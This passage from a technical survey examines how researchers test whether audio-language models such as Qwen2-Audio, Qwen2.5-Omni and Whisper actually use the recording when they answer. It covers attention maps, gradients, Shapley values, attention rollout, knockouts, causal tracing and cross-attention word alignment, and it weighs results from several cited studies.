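Large weights on audio tokens sometimes identify sounds that matter. Park and colleagues fitted a simple formula to predict how much attention each audio token would receive from the other audio positions, then deleted the tokens with the highest predictions. On Voxtral, deleting 10 percent of the tokens this way raised the word error rate by 0.53 more than deleting equally loud tokens did, so attention carried information about importance that loudness did not. But when they deleted 35 percent, choosing tokens by how unpredictable they were did almost as much damage as choosing them by predicted attention.

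### A jump in attention that moved nothing

Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, found a large rise in attention that was irrelevant to the answers. They gave the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni videos with sound and multiple-choice questions about who speaks, when and how. They recorded attention from the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer letter. In most layers, this position attended mainly to text. Attention to the video jumped at layer 31 and stayed high through the last layer, layer 35.

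The extra attention fell on a few video tokens, generally the first one of a frame. Their vectors were much longer than most others and had their largest values in the same three dimensions as the sink in the system prompt. That sink was already present at layer 15, whereas the ones in the video appeared only at layer 31. This map alone is therefore weak evidence that the model checks the video just before it answers.

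To test whether the attention mattered, Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked it in layers 31 to 35:

| What they blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.24% |
| Attention from the last position to video | 42.24% |
| Attention from all text positions to video | 42.31% |
| Attention from all text positions to video and audio | 42.52% |

The last difference is about three questions in a thousand, and the table gives no margin of error, so the small gain means little. The important result is that accuracy did not fall. In this model and on this test, strong attention to video in the last five layers did not mean that the answers still needed information from it. Experiments on earlier layers indicate that the model had already moved the relevant content into the question tokens by then.

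Accuracy is a coarse measure, though, because it would stay the same if blocking the attention corrected as many answers as it made wrong. In their other experiments, Suharitdamrong and colleagues measure changes in the answer's probability, which would have been a more sensitive measure here.

The result is also weak evidence about models that receive only sound. The jump was in attention to video, not audio, and a continuous recording has no obvious equivalent to the start of a frame, where the jump occurred. All the prompts in the study included pictures or video. Blocking the audio as well did not hurt performance, but the picture supplies part of the answer to many of these questions, so the model may have needed less from the sound than it would in an audio-only task. A test with a single answer letter also does not show what happens when a model writes a long description and may need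 to return to the recording for each new sound. For Qwen2-Audio or Audio Flamingo 3, the experiment is mainly a reason to run the same check before interpreting a late peak.

### Gradients and gradient times attention

Vector norms show how much a head adds to the residual stream, but not whether later layers use it. A gradient does take the later layers into account. Let $s$ be the score of an answer, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of $s$ with respect to the head's output $y_i$, that is, the direction in which a small change to $y_i$ would raise the score fastest. Multiplying each attention weight by its own gradient gives

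$$A[i,j]\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial A[i,j]} = A[i,j]\,\big(g_i \cdot f(x_j)\big).$$

This quantity combines the weight, the vector and the response of the later layers, and it can be negative. In the three-position example, the audio token's term had a norm of .20 and the sink's term had a norm of .08. If the audio token's vector is at right angles to $g_i$, it contributes nothing to the score, and the sink contributes more despite its shorter term. The sign and the response of the later layers help explain why this product did so much better than raw weights in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

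However, the product is an estimate based on very small changes, and removing a sound is a large change. The estimate can fail on questions like the one about the moo, where the text and the recording are each enough to answer. The score may have levelled off, so a small change in either source has almost no effect and both gradients are close to zero. Adding up the products over all layers also counts some content more than once, because part of an early head's effect passes through later heads.

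A plain gradient with respect to the audio tokens avoids this double counting because it accounts for every route from the recording to the score. It has the same problem with large changes, and it doesn't necessarily identify the most useful tokens. Park and colleagues compared thirteen measures as guides for discarding three quarters of the audio tokens in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. Total attention from the audio positions gave the highest accuracy, .815, ahead of gradient saliency. They selected tokens using a linear prediction of each measure, which put hard-to-predict measures at a disadvantage. Still, the result shows that a gradient isn't automatically a better guide than attention.

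### Shapley values for audio and text

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are pieces of the input. With $n$ pieces, and with $v(S)$ as the model's score when only the pieces in the set $S$ are present, the value of piece $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

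This is the average change in score when piece $j$ joins the others, taken over all the orders in which the pieces could arrive. Three invented questions, with the whole recording as one piece and the whole text as the other, show how it differs from simply removing the audio:

| Question | Score with neither | Text only | Audio only | Both | Loss without audio | Shapley value of audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
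| Only the audio helps | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each helps the other | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, removing the audio suggests that it contributes nothing, while the Shapley value divides the credit equally. The Shapley value better reflects that the recording could have produced the answer, but it does not show which source the model relied on in the normal run.

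Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, applied this method to two models, Qwen-Audio and MU-LLaMA. They divided the recording into as many short segments as the question had text tokens, masked random combinations of both, and recorded how the scores of the words in the original answer changed. They then added up the absolute Shapley values of the audio segments and divided by the total for audio and text. On multiple-choice questions about music, without a worked example in the prompt, the results were:

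| Model | Accuracy | Audio's part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| MU-LLaMA | .32 | .47 |
| Qwen-Audio | .47 | .21 |

The more accurate model relied less on the audio, though two models are too few to establish a general relationship. Audio's share also did not differ between correct and incorrect answers. When Qwen-Audio described the music instead of answering multiple-choice questions, audio's share averaged 0.73 (the paper prints "0.73%", although its scale runs from 0 to 1). The type of question probably explains much of this change, because multiple-choice options supply the words of the answer, so masking them is bound to have a large effect.

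A low total for audio did not mean that Qwen-Audio ignored the recording. For one clip, it answered that a bell could be heard, and the positive values for the word "bell" were concentrated on the part of the recording where the bell sounds and on the same word in the options. Morais and Fuentes also saw this pattern in the other questions about a single sound. But strong values also appeared at a piano note unrelated to the answer, and the comparison covers only 13 questions.

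The absolute values make the totals harder to interpret because a segment that pushes against the answer counts as much as one that supports it. In MU-LLaMA, the negative values were as strong as the positive ones. Exact Shapley values would also require a run for every possible combination of pieces, so Morais and Fuentes estimate them from a sample, and the random errors in these estimates do not cancel once the signs are removed. Since audio and text have the same number of pieces, errors of equal size on both sides would pull the result towards .5, which is close to MU-LLaMA's apparently balanced score.

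Morais and Fuentes point out further limits of the method. It divides the same recording into shorter segments when the question is longer, and these may become too short to contain a recognisable sound. It replaces masked segments with silence, which may not be neutral for the model. Like a run with silent audio, it also can't show how the audio's contribution moves through the network.

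## The route from the audio to the answer

The third step in inferring audio use from attention requires that the information moving along a displayed path affect the answer. A map of the position that produces the answer covers only the last part of that path, so it can show little attention to the audio even when the answer depends heavily on it. Suppose a user plays a jazz recording and then asks which instrument takes the solo. In layer 10, the position of the word "instrument" attends to the recording and takes up information about a trumpet. In layer 25, the last position of the prompt attends to "instrument" and takes up that information. The answer "trumpet" then depends entirely on the recording, even though the last position may give the audio tokens hardly any weight.

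Researchers look for routes from the audio to the answer either by combining the attention weights of all layers from a normal run, or by interfering with the model and measuring the change in its answer.

### Adding up indirect paths

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which traces attention in a high layer back to the input tokens. Rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that one position takes from another. It multiplies the weights along every path from an input token to a later position and adds up the paths. To represent the residual stream, it mixes each layer's attention matrix $A_\ell$, averaged over heads, with the identity matrix $I$:

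$$\hat{A}_\ell = 0.5\,A_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1$$

Each row of $R$ gives the shares that rollout assigns to the input tokens. An invented model with two layers and three positions shows how it works:

| Attention weights | To audio | To question | To last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, from question | .60 | .40 | 0 |
| Layer 1, from last position | .10 | .10 | .80 |
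| Layer 2, from last position | .02 | .80 | .18 |

In layer 2, the last position gives the audio a weight of .02, which becomes .01 after mixing. The path through the question adds .40 × .30 = .12, and the last position's own attention to the audio in layer 1 adds .59 × .05 = .03. Rollout therefore assigns the audio .16, eight times the direct weight of .02.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer network that had learned to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct class. These changes had a rank correlation of .29 with last-layer attention and .71 with rollout. Rollout's advantage was much smaller in a larger model that classified film reviews, where the correlations with input gradients were .09 for last-layer attention and .13 for rollout.

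*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that these tests used no standard of relevance independent of the network and compared rollout only with raw attention. The first objection has limited force, because a human standard would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, but the lack of other methods in the comparison is a real gap.

Rollout also rests on strong assumptions. It ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward steps, gives the residual stream half the weight in every layer, and has no negative terms, so contributions can never cancel. Abnar and Zuidema worked with a network without a causal mask, and they warn that rollout will favour early tokens in a model that has one, unless researchers first correct for how many positions each token can attend to.

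Attention sinks make this bias extreme. Suppose that in each of 32 layers, every position gives .55 of its attention to a sink at the start of the prompt. Mixing halves that weight to .275, so the share outside the sink is multiplied by .725 at each layer, and rollout assigns the sink more than 99.99 percent of the total. For a model like Qwen2-Audio, uncorrected rollout could hide the recording more than a plain map does.

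A second method from the same paper, attention flow, treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could pass from each input token to the answer. It did about as well as rollout in the last layer, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so it is impractical for a clip with 750 audio tokens. Both methods can point to indirect paths but can't show that the answer depends on them.

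### Blocking a path

Attention knockout tests a path by closing it. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model normally and record the score or probability of the answer.
2. Choose source positions $S$ (such as the audio), target positions $T$ (such as the question) and a set of layers $W$.
3. Run the model again, but forbid the targets to attend to the sources in those layers.
4. Compare the two answers or their probabilities.

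For step 3, researchers change the scores $z$ that enter the softmax:

$$\tilde{z}_{\ell h}[i,j] = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i \in T,\ j \in S \text{ and } \ell \in W \\ z_{\ell h}[i,j] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The exponential of −∞ is zero, so the blocked weights become zero in every head, and the softmax divides the attention among the remaining positions. The five-token row worked out earlier has weights of .50 on the system token, .18 and .07 on two audio tokens, and .18 and .07 on two instruction tokens. Blocking the audio raises the weight on the system token to .67 and the weights on the instruction tokens to .24 and .09. A knockout therefore removes one input and also increases the weights on the others.

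Researchers block a window of several consecutive layers and move it through the network, because if they blocked only one layer, the targets could often get the same information from the next. If a published result used a nine-layer window, an effect "at layer 10" comes from blocking layers 6 to 14.

### Copying internal states between runs

Causal tracing starts from a run without the audio and tries to bring the answer back. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, use three runs:

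1. In the clean run, the model receives the recording and the prompt, and the researchers save its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, silence replaces the recording.
3. In the patched run, the model again receives silence, but the researchers overwrite chosen states with those from the clean run and let the later layers continue from there.

The result is a recovery rate, where $P$ is the probability of the correct answer in each run:

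$$RR = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the probability is .9 with the recording, .5 with silence and .7 after patching, the recovery rate is .2/.4, or one half.

A knockout tests whether the model needs a path when everything else is left intact, while patching tests whether the copied states are enough to restore the answer when the rest of the run has no audio.

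### Through the question or straight to the words

Suharitdamrong and colleagues used attention knockouts with seven-layer windows to trace how sound and video reach an answer letter in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. They measured the relative change in the probability of the letter the model originally chose. This probability fell when they stopped the question tokens from attending to the audio and video in the middle layers. It also fell when they stopped the last position from attending to the question tokens in later layers. Stopping the last position from attending to the audio and video had almost no effect in any window. The content travelled from the recording to the question and from there to the answer, as in the trumpet example.

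How much of the information came from the sound depended on the task. The model used both audio and video for questions about what someone said, or whether someone spoke after a certain event, but mainly video for questions that could be answered from the picture. Preventing audio tokens from attending to audio in other time segments had little effect, probably because the encoder had already combined sounds within each segment.

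The model has 36 layers. When the researchers removed all audio tokens after layer 26, its accuracy on questions about spoken words stayed at 50.25 percent. When they also removed the video after layer 26 and the question text (except the options) after layer 29, accuracy was 49.75 percent. These results agree with the earlier finding that blocking the last five layers did not lower accuracy.

Audio content probably collects in the question because the question comes after the recording. In a different test, the prompt contained four candidate images or sounds, then the question, then a reference item to match with one of the candidates. There, information from the candidates and the question text collected in the reference item instead. Information also moved by a second route, from the candidates to the option letters and then to the last position. When the reference is a sound, a large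 attention weight on its audio tokens can therefore partly reflect information about the images and the question.

Zhang and colleagues compared direct and mediated routes by running knockouts with five-layer windows on four recent models. On speech recognition, blocking generated tokens from attending to the audio generally did the most damage. On MMAU's multiple-choice questions, blocking the prompt from attending to the audio, or the generated tokens from attending to the prompt, usually did more harm. The size of the effects and the layers where they occurred varied considerably between models, and in Step-Audio-R1 the path from prompt to answer also mattered for transcription.

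The difference makes sense because each word of a transcript requires new content from the recording, whereas the question about the trumpet requires one fact that an earlier position can hold. A map of attention from generated words to the audio therefore deserves more trust in transcription, where it covers the main route, than in question answering, where it misses much of that route.

Zhang and colleagues also found a case where information seems to have moved without determining the answer. They joined two short clips and asked what they contained, in which order, or which of them contained a given sound:

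| Model | Genre of one music clip | Questions about two music clips | Word error, one utterance | Word error, two utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 93.83% | 35.33% | 1.68% | 1.86% |
| MiMo-Audio | 85.17% | 45.00% | 3.19% | 4.49% |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 87.83% | 40.00% | 2.21% | 3.13% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 96.00% | 82.67% | 1.43% | 1.53% |

The drop on music is partly due to harder questions, because placing two genres in order is harder than naming one genre from four options. But the genres were often still present in the prompt's internal vectors. For Audio Flamingo Next, simple classifiers trained on the average vector of the prompt tokens identified the genre of a joined clip with up to 90.1 percent accuracy. The model apparently failed to use information that was already in its prompt tokens. However, a classifier may find a pattern that the model's later layers cannot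 use, so the classifiers' accuracy is good evidence that the information was present but weaker evidence about why the answer was wrong.

### Captions and the disagreement about deep layers

Low attention to audio can also coincide with a direct effect. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni by having it describe 500 short videos, half of which had the soundtrack of another video. As the model generated its captions, 40 to 50 percent of the attention went to audio tokens in layers 0 to 5 and almost none in later layers. Attention to video rose to between 20 and 40 percent in layers 15 to 30.

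Selvakumar and colleagues then blocked the generated words from attending to the audio in nine-layer windows and had another language model score the descriptions against reference captions. On the videos with swapped soundtracks, blocking the final layers lowered the score for sound by up to about half. Much of what the model wrote about the audio therefore depended on attention in these layers, even though that attention was near zero on average and the map alone would suggest that the layers ignore the sound. A few heads with large weights could explain this.

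The pattern may be specific to prompts with video. Park and colleagues report that attention to audio tokens, unlike attention to image tokens, is not yet weak after the first layers, where developers often discard image tokens.

Blocking the video instead of the audio raised the score for sound by about half in the final layers, bringing it close to the level for videos with their original soundtrack. The model therefore still had usable information about the sound, but the video was overriding it. The researchers also converted the vectors at the audio positions into their nearest words and found terms such as "keyboard" and "horse". By the same scoring method, these words covered 61.4 percent of the sounds in the swapped videos, compared with 23 percent for the captions.

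These results appear to contradict those of Suharitdamrong and colleagues, who found that the same model's last layers needed neither sound nor video. They suggest that the apparent role of deep layers in captioning may reflect attention to sinks, though they acknowledge that captions and answer letters may use different routes. Sinks may well explain the high attention to video, but they don't explain well why blocking audio did damage, since audio received almost no attention in those layers. The difference in task seems a more likely explanation, because a caption, like a transcript, has to name one thing after another.

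### From the answer options to the answer letter

In a multiple-choice prompt, the options can hold audio content too. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs*, examined how this changes when a model learns from questions that require listening. They trained Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni on 19,480 such questions and measured audio use by replacing each recording with silence and with an unrelated clip:

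$$S_{\text{audio}} = A_{\text{orig}} - \frac{A_{\text{sil}} + A_{\text{mis}}}{2}$$

The three terms on the right are accuracy with the original recording, with silence and with the mismatched clip. The table gives the results for three of their four tests. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much average accuracy changed in the two conditions without the right recording.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in $S_{\text{audio}}$ (points) | Change without the right recording (points) |
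|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, ADQA | 36.9% | 51.1% | +9.3 | +5.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio, MMAR | 41.2% | 52.5% | +6.9 | +4.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio, MMAU | 59.7% | 58.6% | −9.1 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, ADQA | 41.9% | 54.4% | +4.5 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAR | 53.7% | 65.7% | +6.7 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAU | 77.0% | 63.5% | −7.1 | −6.4 |

Sensitivity to the recording rose in every case where accuracy rose, including on the fourth test. But part of each gain in accuracy also appeared without the right recording. On ADQA, a test designed to require listening, almost two thirds of Qwen2.5-Omni's improvement came from better answers in general. Training on questions that require audio thus increased audio use on most of these tests, but the models also became better at guessing.

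In the knockouts, Cho and colleagues blocked attention in windows of nine layers and measured the average change in the probability of the correct letter. Blocking attention from the options to the audio lowered this probability most around layers 8 to 12 in Qwen2-Audio and 10 to 16 in Qwen2.5-Omni, both before and after training. Blocking attention from the answer position to the options made little difference before training, but after training it clearly lowered the probability around layers 18 to 22 in Qwen2-Audio and 20 to 27 in Qwen2.5-Omni. The models already brought audio content into the options before training, and training mainly strengthened the later step that uses the options to choose an answer.

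Before training, the options needed the audio, even though the answer position did not seem to need the options. For Qwen2-Audio, the average hides two opposite effects. Blocking only the correct option lowered the probability of the correct answer, while blocking the wrong ones raised it, and this was already true before training. Qwen2.5-Omni did not show these opposite effects. Its options may have passed their content to later prompt tokens, such as the markers that close the user's turn, and the answer position could then have read it there because the experiment did not block that route.

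Cho and colleagues also switched off the learned changes in one group of layers at a time. Performance fell most when they did this to layers 16 to 23 of Qwen2-Audio and layers 21 to 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni, which roughly match the later step. When they instead trained only one group of layers from the outset, layers 8 to 15 of Qwen2-Audio were enough to match or nearly match full training on the three tests that improved, but no single group was enough in Qwen2.5-Omni. So the layers a trained model depends on most are not necessarily the ones that must change for it to learn the task.

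### Late fusion in Qwen and early reading by the options

Chen and colleagues reach an apparently opposite conclusion about Qwen2-Audio. They asked five models about an animal sound or about a speaker's emotion, gender or language. Each prompt listed the possible answers and ended with the start of the reply, such as "The speaker's gender is". When they copied the states of all text tokens in one layer from the clean run, recovery was near zero in the early layers of Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio and rose sharply only between about layers 18 and 31. In DeSTA2 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, recovery rose gradually and levelled off after layer 15. In Voxtral, it reached its maximum much earlier, at least for emotion and gender.

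Chen and colleagues call these patterns late, progressive and early fusion, and infer that the Qwen models process text and sound separately for most of their depth. This seems hard to reconcile with the fact that blocking the options from attending to the audio around layer 10 damages Qwen2-Audio's answers.

Knockout and patching can give seemingly contradictory results for the same mechanism because they leave different parts of the computation unchanged. Chen and colleagues overwrite only the text tokens, so the audio tokens still represent silence, and every layer after the patch can attend to them. Suppose the model answers correctly only if the option tokens attend to the audio around layer 10 and the last position attends to it again around layer 22. Knocking out the attention at layer 10 would make the answer wrong. Yet copying clean text states into layer 12 would restore almost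 nothing, because the last position would still attend to silence at layer 22.

Low recovery in layer 12 therefore shows that the text states at that depth were not enough to recover the answer when the remaining layers still processed silent audio. Those states may still have contained information from the recording, so this evidence doesn't establish that Qwen models keep sound and text separate until the last third of the network.

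The ends of the recovery curve are also fixed in advance. Before the first layer, the text tokens are identical in the clean and silent runs, so copying them changes nothing. After the last layer, the copied states include the one that produces the answer, so recovery is complete. Every model's curve must therefore rise from 0 to 1, and only the depth and shape of the rise are informative. Because the last token's state produces the answer, it is unsurprising that this token gave the highest recovery in all models when Chen and colleagues patched one token at a time.

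Their other result for single tokens is more informative and is consistent with the knockout results. In the Qwen models, copying the state of the answer option in a middle layer restored some of the probability on questions about animals. The effect was presumably small, since copying all the text tokens at similar depths restored little. The prompts may explain some of the remaining difference. Cho and colleagues' models had to match the sound to an option and answer with its letter, while Chen and colleagues' models could complete the sentence directly with "male" or "female".

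To help settle the matter, researchers could copy the clean text states into layer 12 and also block all text tokens from attending to the silent audio in later layers. If the answer returned, the copied text states would already have held enough information from the recording. If it did not, the model would probably need to use the audio again after layer 12, although the blocking itself might disrupt the run.

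### When audio and text compete for the answer

The same question about the route arises when the prompt contains a false statement about the recording. *Who Wins the Conflict?* looks for the components that carry information from the audio and from the text in Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, another open audio-language model. Each test item pairs a spoken sentence with a written version that differs in one detail, such as "two times" instead of "three times", and the model chooses between the two versions.

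To find the components, the paper compares runs on each pair of sentences, one medium at a time, and uses gradients to estimate how much each attention head and feed-forward neuron contributes to the difference. It keeps the highest-scoring 20 percent for Qwen2-Audio and 10 percent for Ultravox and calls these sets circuits. In Qwen2-Audio, the text and audio circuits share almost no components at the sentence positions. They overlap much more at the question and the answer, where the researchers could exchange one circuit for the other with little loss. This supports the mediated route because it suggests that the question tokens hold content from speech and text in a similar form.

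The paper then switches off the circuits by setting their components to average values. The table shows how often the models followed the audio:

| Model and type of conflict | Normal run | Text circuit off | Audio circuit off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, adjective | .33 | .82 | .13 | .45 |
| Qwen2-Audio, negation | .40 | .67 | .45 | .55 |
| Ultravox, adjective | .37 | .92 | .04 | .39 |
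| Ultravox, number | .18 | .95 | .00 | .35 |

With the text circuit off, both models usually answered from the recording, so the audio information was available even where they had followed the text. The paper concludes that the text pathway actively suppresses intact audio representations. Active suppression is a stronger claim than the table supports. A model without any suppression, which adds up the evidence for each option and picks the larger total, would also switch to the audio once the written evidence is gone. That the audio representations are intact partly follows from the token order, because when the audio comes first, the text cannot change anything at the audio positions.

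The paper also tries to strengthen the audio through back-patching, which copies the audio's representations from late layers into earlier ones. Across eight languages, the rate of following the audio rose from .30 to .46 in Qwen2-Audio and from .41 to .48 in Ultravox. More random answers cannot fully explain these increases. With two options, randomness would push the rate towards .5, but Ultravox's rate on German sentences about time rose from .54 to .67. The copied representations seem to contain information about the sound that the model can use, at least in some languages and types of conflict.

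### What causal interventions can miss

Results from causal tracing depend on what replaces the recording. Chen and colleagues defend silence as a neutral baseline that removes the sound while keeping the number of audio tokens. But earlier experiments showed that silence can itself change answers, and Qwen2.5-Omni's responses often include a statement that it hears nothing. A patch may therefore restore an answer partly by removing the information that the clip is silent. DeSTA2.5-Audio adds a transcript only if it detects speech, so its clean and silent runs may differ in the transcript as well as the sound.

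Cho and colleagues average silence with unrelated clips to depend less on either. The pairs in *Who Wins the Conflict?* are better where they are available, because the two recordings differ only in the detail that decides the answer. Such pairs are easy to make for a spoken number but harder for the mood of a piece of music.

All these interventions also put a model into states it never reaches in normal use. A patched run combines text states from a clip of a barking dog with audio states from silence. A knockout redistributes attention to the remaining tokens, as in the five-token row, and the change in the answer may come from that extra attention. *Who Wins the Conflict?* sets components to their average values, which keeps them closer to their usual range, but the combination may still be unusual.

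A model in such a state can fail for reasons unrelated to its use of the audio. Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Demonstrations Fail*, gave Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal several labeled example clips, followed by a new clip and no written instruction. When the researchers blocked attention to the example labels in all layers, accuracy fell to almost zero on both four-way emotion classification and speaker gender, where random guessing would have scored about 25 and 50 percent respectively. The models had evidently stopped giving answers in the expected form, so the drop is weak evidence about whether they could still detect emotion or gender from the audio. Blocking attention to the examples' audio did less harm, except for gender in Qwen2.5-Omni. In transcription, the two kinds of blocking were about equally harmful.

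Backup paths cause the opposite error, in which a path looks unimportant because another can replace it. On Selvakumar and colleagues' videos with their original soundtracks, blocking the audio lowered the score for sound by only about 10 percent, because the picture usually revealed what the sound was. With swapped soundtracks, the picture no longer provided this backup, and blocking the audio had a much larger effect. The same can happen between layers. If the last position can read the recording at both layer 12 and layer 24, blocking any seven-layer window leaves at least one of these paths open, so every window may look harmless. Suharitdamrong and colleagues' finding that there is no direct flow from audio to the answer would be more secure if blocking that path in all layers at once also had no effect. Zhang and colleagues warn that a small effect doesn't prove that a path carries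 no information.

Many of the experiments also leave out questions that the model answers incorrectly. This is reasonable, because it is hard to interpret damage to an answer that was already wrong, but it means the results describe how the models succeed. Zhang and colleagues' knockouts, for instance, come mostly from questions that the models solve reliably, so they cannot show directly where the answers about joined clips go wrong. Chen and colleagues also drop questions that the model answers correctly when given silence, so their fusion curves apply to answers that changed with the audio and cannot show how often a model answers from the text alone.

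Selecting correct answers doesn't remove lucky guesses. On the test that Suharitdamrong and colleagues used, the model answered 42.24 percent of the four-option questions correctly. If it guessed at random on every question it couldn't solve, it would have solved about 23 percent and got another 19 percent right by chance, so almost half of its correct answers would be luck. Including these answers in an average could make a path look less important than it is for the questions that the model solves. Because every selected answer starts out correct, accuracy can also only fall, so even a random disturbance will appear to do damage. A fairer comparison would block the same number of unrelated tokens in the same layers and check whether blocking the audio does more harm.

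## Where in the recording the attention falls

Attention can affect an answer even when it falls on the wrong part of the recording. Most of the knockouts above blocked all the audio tokens at once, so they can show that an answer depended on the audio but not on which part of it. The fourth step of the inference requires the attended stretch to contain the sound that the answer reports, so if the map for the jazz recording peaks at second 12, the trumpet has to be playing then.

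Speech recognition is the easiest task for testing whether attention falls on the right part of a recording. The words in a transcript occur in the recording in order, each at a definite time, so researchers can compare the peaks in an attention map with those times.

### Word times from cross-attention

Many audio-language models use Whisper's encoder. Whisper itself is a complete speech recogniser, with a decoder that receives the encoder's output through cross-attention. Each row of cross-attention weights covers audio alone, so it can show only where in the audio the weight falls. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) gives the intuition for estimating word times from these rows. Each encoder vector covers about 25 milliseconds of sound, with a new vector every 20 milliseconds, and the vectors with the largest weights while the decoder generates a word should be the ones that cover that word.

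One row seldom marks a clear start and end. Researchers therefore combine the rows with dynamic time warping, an algorithm that finds the best match between two sequences that both run forwards. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, average the maps of selected heads into one map $\bar{A}$, with a row for each token $i$ and a column for each time step $j$. The algorithm then looks for the path through this map that collects the most attention:

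$$S(i,j) = \frac{\bar{A}_{i,j}}{\|\bar{A}_{:,j}\|_2} + \max\{S(i-1,j-1),\ S(i,j-1),\ S(i-1,j)\},$$

where the denominator is the norm of column $j$. $S(i,j)$ is the largest total that any path can collect between the first token at the first time step and token $i$ at step $j$. Each move goes to the next token, the next time step or both, and never backwards. Tracing the best path back from the end gives each token a first and a last time step.

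In an invented example with two words and four steps of 20 milliseconds, the values are:

| | 0–20 ms | 20–40 ms | 40–60 ms | 60–80 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dark", weight | .60 | .30 | .05 | .05 |
| "suit", weight | .05 | .15 | .40 | .40 |
| "dark", divided by column norm | 1.00 | .89 | .12 | .12 |
| "suit", divided by column norm | .08 | .45 | .99 | .99 |

The best path stays on "dark" for two steps, moves to "suit" within the second step and stays there. It scores 1.00 + .89 + .45 + .99 + .99 = 4.32, while a path that changes words in the third step scores about 4.0. The word boundary therefore falls between 20 and 40 milliseconds. The algorithm returns times in order from any map, even a meaningless one, so only the accuracy of the times, not their order, is evidence that attention follows the speech.

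Whisper medium has 384 cross-attention heads, and most are no use for this purpose. Yeh and colleagues score each head by adding the norms of its rows and columns. The score is high when each token attends to few time steps and each time step receives attention from few tokens. They keep the ten highest-scoring heads for each recording. They also run the decoder a second time on its own transcript, spelled out letter by letter instead of in Whisper's usual word pieces, because shorter tokens give a finer map.

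The table shows F1 scores out of 100. A predicted word ending counts as correct if it is within 50 milliseconds of that word's true ending.

| Source of the word times | Read sentences (TIMIT) | Meetings (AMI) |
|---|---|---|
| Best head for each recording, chosen with the true times | 90.4 | 75.2 |
| Ten most concentrated heads | 80.7 | 61.9 |
| Single most concentrated head | 35.2 | 43.5 |
| All 384 heads | 42.4 | 28.0 |
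| Upper half of the layers, word pieces | 64.0 | 47.1 |
| Gradient norms, word pieces | 63.2 | 44.5 |

For comparison, the Montreal Forced Aligner, a standard tool for timing speech, scores 91.0 on TIMIT. At a tolerance of 100 milliseconds, the ten heads score 94.7 and the aligner scores 98.0. Nobody trained Whisper to produce these alignments, so the heads' scores are strong evidence that attention in some of them closely tracks the spoken words.

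The result depends heavily on which heads the map includes. Averaging all of them roughly halved the score. The head with the most concentrated attention also scored badly and was not the best-aligned head for any recording in either test, so a sharp peak alone doesn't show that a head's attention falls on the right word. Yeh and colleagues found no small, fixed set of heads that worked consistently across recordings.

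The length of audio each vector covers limits how precisely attention maps can time words. In Canary-1B, a recogniser with one vector per 80 milliseconds, the best heads scored 63.8 at a tolerance of 50 milliseconds and 84.1 at 100. Voxtral's audio tokens also cover 80 milliseconds each, so its maps are unlikely to give finer word times.

These alignments also don't fully explain how the model produced its output. The letter-by-letter map comes from a second run in which the decoder receives the finished transcript, so the map shows where the words occur in the recording but not how the model first recognised them. A head can also follow the speech even where the output hardly depends on the audio. After "the United States of", a decoder could write "America" from the preceding words alone, while one of its heads still attends to the moment when the speaker says it.

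### How well cross-attention matches measured importance

*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) tested whether cross-attention falls on the sounds that affect the output. The researchers used three models that they could train or inspect fully: an English speech recogniser with 125 million parameters, and two larger models, with 474 million and 878 million parameters, that transcribe and translate English and Italian. The test recordings were about nine hours of European Parliament speeches.

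Their measure of importance is SPES, an attribution method from the same group. It divides the spectrogram into small patches of similar energy and blanks each patch with a probability of one half. It repeats this 20,000 times and records how much the model's probabilities for each output token change. Patches that change the probabilities most when blanked receive high saliency. To match the attention map, the researchers then kept only the highest saliency across all frequencies at each time step. For a second comparison, they blanked the encoder's output vectors instead of the spectrogram patches, which removes the effect of mixing inside the encoder.

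They measured agreement with Pearson's correlation, where 1 means the two maps rise and fall in exact proportion. The table gives results for attention averaged over all heads and layers.

| Model and task | Agreement with importance of the sound | Agreement with importance of the encoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| English recogniser | .58 | .75 |
| Largest model, English transcription | .62 | .72 |
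| Largest model, Italian transcription | .49 | .63 |
| Largest model, English to Italian | .55 | .68 |
| Largest model, Italian to English | .54 | .57 |

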